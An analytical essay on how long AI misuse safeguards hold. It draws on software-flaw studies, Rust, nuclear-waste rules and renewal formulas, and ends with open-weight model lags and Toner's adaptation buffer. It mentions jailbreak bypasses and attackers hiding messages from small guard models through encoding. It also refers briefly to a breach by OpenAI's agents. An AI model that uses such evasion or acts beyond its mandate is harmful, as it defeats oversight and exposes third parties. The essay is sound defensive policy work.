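Recent findings by an AI model give reason to think that reports of flaws in OpenBSD fell partly because of the limits of the people searching. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The flaw was in a feature added in 1998, so it was probably there for nearly all of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

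The same model had a similar effect on Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that version 150 fixed 271 flaws the model had identified. An older Anthropic model had led to 22 fixes in version 148. By comparison, the 1,630 flaws in Shi and colleagues' data come to about 180 a year, although the two sources may count flaws differently.

Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. He may well be right about any one version of Firefox. But developers keep adding code, which can introduce new flaws, so somebody has to keep searching.

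### Removing a whole class of flaw

Many of the most serious software flaws involve memory. For example, if a program reserves room for ten characters and then copies in twelve, the last two overwrite whatever was stored next to that space, and an attacker may be able to use this to take control. C and C++ allow such mistakes, but Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them. Its compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that could use memory after releasing it, and running programs check that they stay within the space they reserved.

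Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019, and left most of the old code in place. Google (2024) reports that memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, although most of the code was still in unsafe languages. The number of memory flaws also fell, so the lower share doesn't just reflect more flaws of other kinds. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share was below 20% by November 2025.

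Google explains the speed of the decline by the age of the remaining unsafe code. If flaws have an average lifetime of λ years, then after *t* years the share still present is

e^(−t/λ).

If flaws decay exponentially and last 2.5 years on average, five-year-old code keeps e⁻², or about 14%, of its original flaws, and new code has 7.4 times as many per line. Once programmers stop adding unsafe code, ordinary repair gradually removes the remaining flaws. This calculation is only a rough guide, because Ozment and Schechter found that exponential models didn't fit OpenBSD.

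Vander Stoep counts one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million, compared with a historical figure of around 1,000 per million for C and C++. A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, but even the top of a 95% confidence interval would be only about 1.1 per million. The comparison still somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had less time to find flaws in newer code. The figures also come from Google, which develops Android.

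The protection isn't complete, because about 4% of Android's Rust code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", which programmers need for jobs such as controlling hardware. The one flaw Google found was in unsafe code, and a separate defence in Android's memory system would have stopped attackers from exploiting it. Carlini and colleagues also report a memory flaw in an unsafe operation in a program written in a memory-safe language.

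Removing a class of flaw didn't slow Google's developers down either. They spent about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than in C++, and had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Tamper-resistant training for AI compares poorly, since TAR made the model noticeably worse at ordinary subjects.

Rust's memory protections work because engineers can define a memory error exactly and a compiler can check for it. AI developers have no comparably exact definition of a harmful answer.

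### Nuclear waste: how long can anyone rely on upkeep?

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico holds waste from the American nuclear weapons programme in a bed of salt about 650 metres underground. The salt slowly closes round the containers and seals them in. It is a *passive barrier*, meaning that it works without maintenance. *Active institutional control* means that people guard, monitor and repair the site. Markers and archives fall between the two because they need little attention but protect the site only if future readers understand them.

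The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule for this kind of waste, 40 CFR Part 191, limits how much radioactive material may escape over 10,000 years. It calls for operators to maintain active control of the site for as long as practicable. But when they calculate whether the site will meet the limits, they may count the benefit of active control for only the first 100 years, or 1% of the period.

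Suppose, for example, that people would drill into an unguarded site once every 2,000 years on average, and that guards would stop them all. An operator who could count on guards for the full 10,000 years would expect no boreholes. Under the 100-year limit, the operator has to expect about five (9,900 divided by 2,000) and show that the site could withstand them.

The agency's criteria for the New Mexico site, 40 CFR Part 194, let the operator assume that warning markers and records will make drilling less likely for several hundred years at most, but never that they will prevent it completely. Part 191 also requires both natural and engineered barriers, and a site from which people could still remove most of the waste for a reasonable time after burial.

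The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1982 rule on shallow burial of less dangerous waste, 10 CFR Part 61, takes the same approach. Operators may rely on institutional control for no more than 100 years after the site passes to its long-term owner. Class C waste, the most hazardous kind the rule generally accepts, requires either at least five metres of cover or a barrier that will protect accidental intruders for at least 500 years.

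These rules require maintenance, but they don't let the operator use a promise of future maintenance to justify a weak barrier. AI regulators could apply the same idea by asking a provider to show what would happen if it stopped updating its classifiers.

The comparison is limited mainly because AI safeguards face deliberate attack. Attackers can study a safeguard and tell others how to defeat it, unlike the water that corrodes a container. Even the intruders in these rules are mostly people who dig by accident. Engineers can measure how fast metal corrodes and salt moves and extrapolate with some confidence, but they have no similar way to predict what attackers will know about language models in ten years.

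### Do these lessons apply to AI?

Each software flaw sits in particular lines of code, and correcting those lines removes it, so developers can work through a finite list of flaws. A language model's refusals depend on huge numbers of weights rather than particular lines, and retraining to fix one flaw may change all of those weights. Even if the attack surface is finite in principle, developers can't assume that each repair leaves one flaw fewer.

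AI systems also change too quickly to mature as OpenBSD did. Most of OpenBSD's code stayed the same for seven and a half years, while Anthropic updates Fable every few months. Each retrained model may bring new weaknesses as well as improvements. The collection of past attacks is the part most likely to improve with age, since a company can keep it and use it to train every later guard, as Sangfor does. Testing whether the safeguards themselves improve would require tracking successful attacks over several versions and recording how much effort went into finding them, which the OpenBSD study couldn't do.

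Repairs to AI safeguards generalise, but less cleanly than repairs to code. Adding a missing length check stops every input too long for that piece of memory, whatever the input contains. Peng and colleagues' retrained guard, by contrast, worked much less well against modified versions of the strategies it had learned. A wider repair can also turn away honest users, as Anthropic found when it blocked the Fable 5 bypass.

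The closest AI equivalent of a memory-safe language may be a limit on what an agent's tools can do. If an agent has no way to make payments, a jailbreak can't give it one. Engineers can define this limit exactly and enforce it in ordinary software, though they lose every legitimate use of the missing tool. Filtering the training data also removes a whole range of abilities at once, though not permanently in an open-weight model.

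None of the AI safeguards discussed so far relies on a known hard problem for its strength. Erase-and-check has a proof, but it assumes that a filter will recognise the original harmful request. The only evidence that tamper-resistant training makes attacks harder is that some attacks have failed. Even in cryptography, failed attacks are weak evidence when few people have tried for long. SIKE, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers, had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process in 2022 when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke one version in about an hour on a single processor core.

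Attackers can sometimes use a hard problem against the defender, for example by disguising a message so that a powerful model can decode it but a small guard model can't. Developers can use ordinary encryption to protect a hosted model's weights from theft, but encryption doesn't control what the model will say.

A provider that hosts its model has better control over updates than most software companies, because it doesn't have to wait for users to install them. Its safety case can therefore rely partly on upkeep, for as long as the provider has the staff and money for it.

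If regulators applied the reasoning of the nuclear rules to an open-weight model, they would not let its publisher count future upkeep as protection, even for the first day. The publisher would have to justify the release using only the safeguards it had built into the weights.

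## How often should a safeguard be renewed, and how long must it hold?

A provider that relies on renewing its safeguards has to choose how often to renew them. Attackers can exploit a broken safeguard for months if the provider waits too long, but constant updates cost more money and may add new faults. Industrial safety engineers have a simple formula for choosing the interval. The right interval also depends on how long the provider needs the protection, which may be only a few months if another developer is about to release an equally capable model without safeguards.

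### The share of time a safeguard is broken

Suppose breaks arrive at random at a rate of λ a month, so that a working safeguard survives another *t* months with probability e^(−λt). The provider doesn't notice a break when it happens, but tests the safeguard every τ months and repairs any break, leaving the safeguard as good as new.

At time *t* after a renewal, the safeguard is broken with probability 1 − e^(−λt). The average of this over the whole interval is the share of time the safeguard is broken:

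U = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ).

The share depends only on the product λτ. When λτ is small, U is about λτ/2, because a break happens on average halfway through the interval and lasts for the other half. Halving the interval then roughly halves the share.

The table compares two safeguards with invented rates. The weak one breaks at a rate of 0.5 a month, and the strong one at 0.02 a month, which makes it 25 times stronger.

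| Time between renewals | Weak safeguard broken | Strong safeguard broken |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 6% | 0.2% |
| One month | 21% | 1% |
| Six months | 68% | 6% |
| Two years | 92% | 21% |

By this measure, a weak safeguard renewed every month does as well as a strong one left alone for two years.

The two safeguards are still quite different for an attacker. Over two years, the weak safeguard breaks in nine or ten of the 24 months and stays broken for about 16 days each time. The strong one has a 62% chance of never breaking, but if it does, it stays broken for 13 months on average. An attacker who needs a single answer will almost certainly get past the weak safeguard at some point. One who needs three months of uninterrupted help would have to keep finding new ways past the weak safeguard, but has about a one-in-three chance of getting that help under the strong one.

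### Proof tests in industry

The formula comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment meant to prevent accidents. An emergency valve on a storage tank may sit unused for years. If it sticks, nobody will know until the tank overfills or somebody tests the valve, so operators run a *proof test* at fixed intervals. In their teaching slides *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand derive the chance that such equipment fails when needed, which equals the average share of time it is out of action. In one example, a part fails twice in every million hours and the operator tests it once a year. On average, it would pass about 56 tests before failing one and be out of action about 0.9% of the time.

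Full tests are expensive and may mean stopping production, so operators also run partial tests that find only some faults. Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, studied a fire-prevention system with six oxygen sensors and a full test every year. Adding a partial test every three months, which caught an estimated 42% of faults, made the system a fifth as likely to fail when needed. Spacing the same number of tests unevenly reduced the risk by another 10%. The gaps were shorter towards the end of the year, when missed faults had built up.

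Most of the fivefold gain came from having six sensors. By the same formulas, a single sensor would still have been out of action about 16% of the time, down from about 23%. Backups also help much less when they fail for the same reason. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a system needs two of its three parts to work, and 10% of failures have a shared cause. Those shared failures account for about 87% of the time the system is out of action. Two guard classifiers trained on the same examples could easily miss the same cases.

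*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) warns that testing too often makes human error more likely. Suppose 5% of updates to a safeguard open a new hole that lasts until the next update. The weak safeguard would then be broken 25% of the time with monthly updates and 10% with weekly ones. However often the provider updated it, it would be broken at least 5% of the time. If hurried updates contain more mistakes, updating more often could make the safeguard worse.

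### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission is that attackers choose when to strike. Whether a tank starts to overfill doesn't depend on whether its valve is stuck, so the share of time the valve is stuck is a fair estimate of the chance that it fails when needed. But an attacker who has found a break, or read about one on a forum, attacks while the safeguard is broken. A safeguard that is broken 21% of the time could therefore fail in far more than 21% of serious attacks.

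The formula also assumes a constant rate of breaks. *Performance assessment of subsea safety systems subject to heterogeneous failure modes* calls this assumption "not very realistic" because mechanical parts wear out. AI safeguards don't wear out, but attackers learn, which also raises the rate of breaks over time. Renewing a safeguard can undo what attackers have learned, as changing a password does, but a formula with a constant rate leaves out this benefit.

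Renewal rarely repairs every break. Suppose the provider's monthly renewal repairs nine out of ten breaks in the weak safeguard, and only a yearly overhaul repairs the rest. By Brissaud and colleagues' formula, the safeguard would then be broken 39% of the time, compared with 21% if monthly renewal repaired every break.

Monitoring reduces the time a safeguard is broken. Liu and Rausand, in *Proof testing of safety-instrumented systems*, distinguish failures that equipment detects in itself almost at once from those that last until the next proof test. If a provider noticed and repaired half of all breaks immediately, the weak safeguard would be broken about 12% of the time with monthly renewal.

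The formula omits the time a repair takes. If each repair took 16 hours, as Sangfor's updates do, the weak safeguard would be broken for about another 1% of the time. Lundteigen and Rausand leave out repair time when the operator puts the plant into a safe state before the repair. Anthropic took a similar precaution when it withdrew Fable 5, although this left its customers with no model to use.

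Both rates in the table may be too optimistic. Expert testers have broken leading systems in hours, so a provider that faced such people continuously would need a much higher λ. The formula also measures time rather than harm, so a break that only one person knows about counts the same as one that thousands are using.

### Spending on discovery or on repair

The renewal formula assumes that breaks are accidents. Majumdar and Chavan instead model a game in which an attacker decides whether attacking is worthwhile. The game covers one weakness at a time.

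1. The defender chooses *m*, the rate at which it finds and fixes the weakness before anyone exploits it, and μ, the rate at which it repairs the system after a break.
2. The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort *a* to spend, at a cost of c_A per unit. Each unit of effort raises the attacker's rate of discovery by *r*.
3. The two sides race to find the weakness. The attacker wins with probability ra/(ra + m).
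4. If the attacker wins, the exploit works for an average time of 1/μ, and the attacker gains *v* for each unit of that time.

The attacker's expected profit is

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c_A a.

The first small amount of effort brings in about vr/(mμ) per unit, and later effort brings in less. If even the first effort costs more than it brings in, the attacker does best to stay away. This happens when

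mμ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c_A.

The threshold θ is high when an exploit is valuable and easy to find, and low when attacks are expensive. If mμ is below θ, the attacker's best choice of effort leads to a compromise with probability

p = 1 − √(mμ/θ),

and the expected compromise time is p/μ. The table uses θ = 4.

| Discovery rate m | Repair rate μ | Chance of compromise | Expected compromise time |
|---|---|---|---|
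| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 0 |

Doubling either the discovery rate or the repair rate lowers the chance of compromise by the same amount, because that chance depends only on the product of the two. Faster repair lowers it because the attacker expects to gain less from an exploit that will soon stop working, and so searches less. Doubling the repair rate also halves how long each compromise lasts, so the expected time compromised is half what it is after doubling the discovery rate. Doubling both rates raises the product to 4, and the attacker gives up.

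### When deterrence costs too much

A defender may sensibly stop before that point, because discovery and repair both cost money and each further improvement in discovery prevents less loss than the one before. Majumdar and Chavan assume that the defender loses *L* for each unit of time the system is compromised. If the discovery rate starts at m₀, full deterrence is the cheapest policy when raising the discovery rate by one unit costs at most L/(2θ), or when raising the repair rate by one unit costs at most Lm₀²/(2θ²).

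With L = 8, θ = 4 and both rates starting at 1, those limits are 1 and 0.25. In one of their examples, a unit of discovery costs 1.5 and a unit of repair costs 2, so both costs are above their limits. The defender can then choose among three policies.

| Policy | Spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both rates at 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Raise discovery to 1.09 and repair to 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
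| Deter the attacker completely | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |

The middle policy is cheapest, even though it leaves a one-in-three chance of compromise. Nearly all of its spending goes on repair.

The numbers are illustrative, as Majumdar and Chavan say. The defender in the game counts only its own losses, but most of the harm from a misused AI model would fall on other people. A company that ignored that harm would use too small a value for *L* and stop too early, which is a standard economic argument for regulation or liability.

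The advantage of repair also depends on the harm growing with time. This is plausible for someone who uses a jailbroken model every day to attack companies. It is much less plausible for someone who needs one set of instructions for making a pathogen, because they can keep the instructions after the repair. In that case the defender should spend its money on discovery, or on a stronger safeguard from the start. The publisher of an open-weight model can't rely on repair either. Its repair rate for downloaded copies is practically zero, so mμ can't reach θ, however carefully it tests before release.

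The attacker's gain *v* can also fall over time. Once an open-weight model offers the same abilities without safeguards, an attacker gains very little by breaking into a hosted one. Attackers are then easy to deter, but mainly because the safeguard has little left to protect.

### Using a safeguard to buy time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner bases a strategy on this loss of exclusivity. The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. She reports that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

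Restricting access to the most advanced systems can work for a while because few organisations can build them, but restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox, gets harder every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

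Toner calls the period between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyberattacks, this could mean helping power and water companies improve their security, building the newest AI abilities into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring for outbreaks. Toner isn't a specialist in either field and offers these only as rough ideas.

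On this view, a safeguard succeeds if it holds until the defences are ready, so even a lasting safeguard fails if nobody uses the time to prepare them.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of models that match the frontier, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that controlling which systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want society to reduce the harm a given ability does once it has spread.

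### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough estimate of how long a safeguard on one model stays useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures general ability with an index that combines many tests. UK AISI measures the lag for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

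| Date of estimate | Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI's October figure comes from a different test and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

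The real lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But it adds that private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may make those models look worse than they are. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 still "significantly less capable" in cyber than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the American and British institutes reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, a stronger model than GLM-5.2.

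These figures are also averages from the recent past. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

With those reservations, a safeguard against cyber misuse has perhaps half a year before a determined attacker can get similar help elsewhere, or about a year if the public tests show only half the real gap. Switching to an open-weight model would also save the attacker money. UK AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the older closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open-weight models' own safeguards barely hindered its tests.

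A strong safeguard is much easier to manage if it has to last only six months. In the example above, the strong safeguard would be broken for 6% of that time without any renewal. The weak one would be broken for 68% of the six months, so it would still need frequent repair.

The provider can't stop after six months, though, because each better model brings abilities that nobody can get elsewhere. If a company released a better model every three months and open-weight models lagged by six months, it would always have about two models that needed protection. It could relax the safeguards on older models and move its staff to the new ones. That would make sense for abilities that attackers can get elsewhere, but not for any in which open-weight models are still far behind.

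### Harms that need longer protection

Six months is enough only if defenders can prepare in that time. Software makers sometimes can, since they can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. But users aren't protected until they install the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research, includes an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

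Organisations that depend on old equipment need much longer to adapt. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models also help defenders, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend against the breach by OpenAI's agents. Papadatos, a critic, calls Delangue's argument overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

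The case for longer protection is strongest in biology. A software company can send a repair to every customer overnight, but vaccines, stockpiles and monitoring networks take years to build. Instructions for making a pathogen also stay useful for longer than a software exploit, which stops working on systems that have been patched.

Suppose biological defences take 36 months to build, and open-weight models match the first dangerous model six months after it appears. If work on the defences starts when the first dangerous model appears, the world is exposed for 30 months. Delaying open releases by a year would cut this to 18 months, and also forecasting the danger a year in advance would cut it to six. Keeping the first model's safeguard working perfectly for all 36 months wouldn't shorten the exposure, because attackers would use the open-weight models.

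This problem may already be real. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. UK AISI reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. If open-weight models lagged by four to eight months in biology, as outside estimates cited by UK AISI suggest they do in general, that buffer would have run out by the end of 2026. The lag in biology could be longer, particularly if publishers of open weights filter their training data, but the cyber tests can't settle this, and UK AISI warns against applying them to other abilities.

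A ten-year requirement would be extremely demanding for a safeguard that nobody renews. By the renewal formula, such a safeguard could break no more than about once a century on average to spend less than 5% of those ten years broken. The strong safeguard in the example would meet the same limit if its provider renewed it every five months, but the provider and every other developer with a comparable model would have to keep this up for all ten years.

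The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues against some people's conclusion that governments should stop such models from spreading at all. It says that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, constant investment and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. A model's weights are harder to control because they are a file that anyone can copy.

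Toner accepts that her strategy may fail. The buffer may be too short, the defences may be too hard to build, or a new technique may suddenly make already downloaded models much more dangerous. She still prefers it to permanent restriction and supports modest delays to open releases. Such delays seem easier to justify for biology than for most other harms, because each extra month goes towards building defences that take years. Some of those defences also work whichever model an attacker uses. For example, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous one even if the instructions came from a model with no safeguards.
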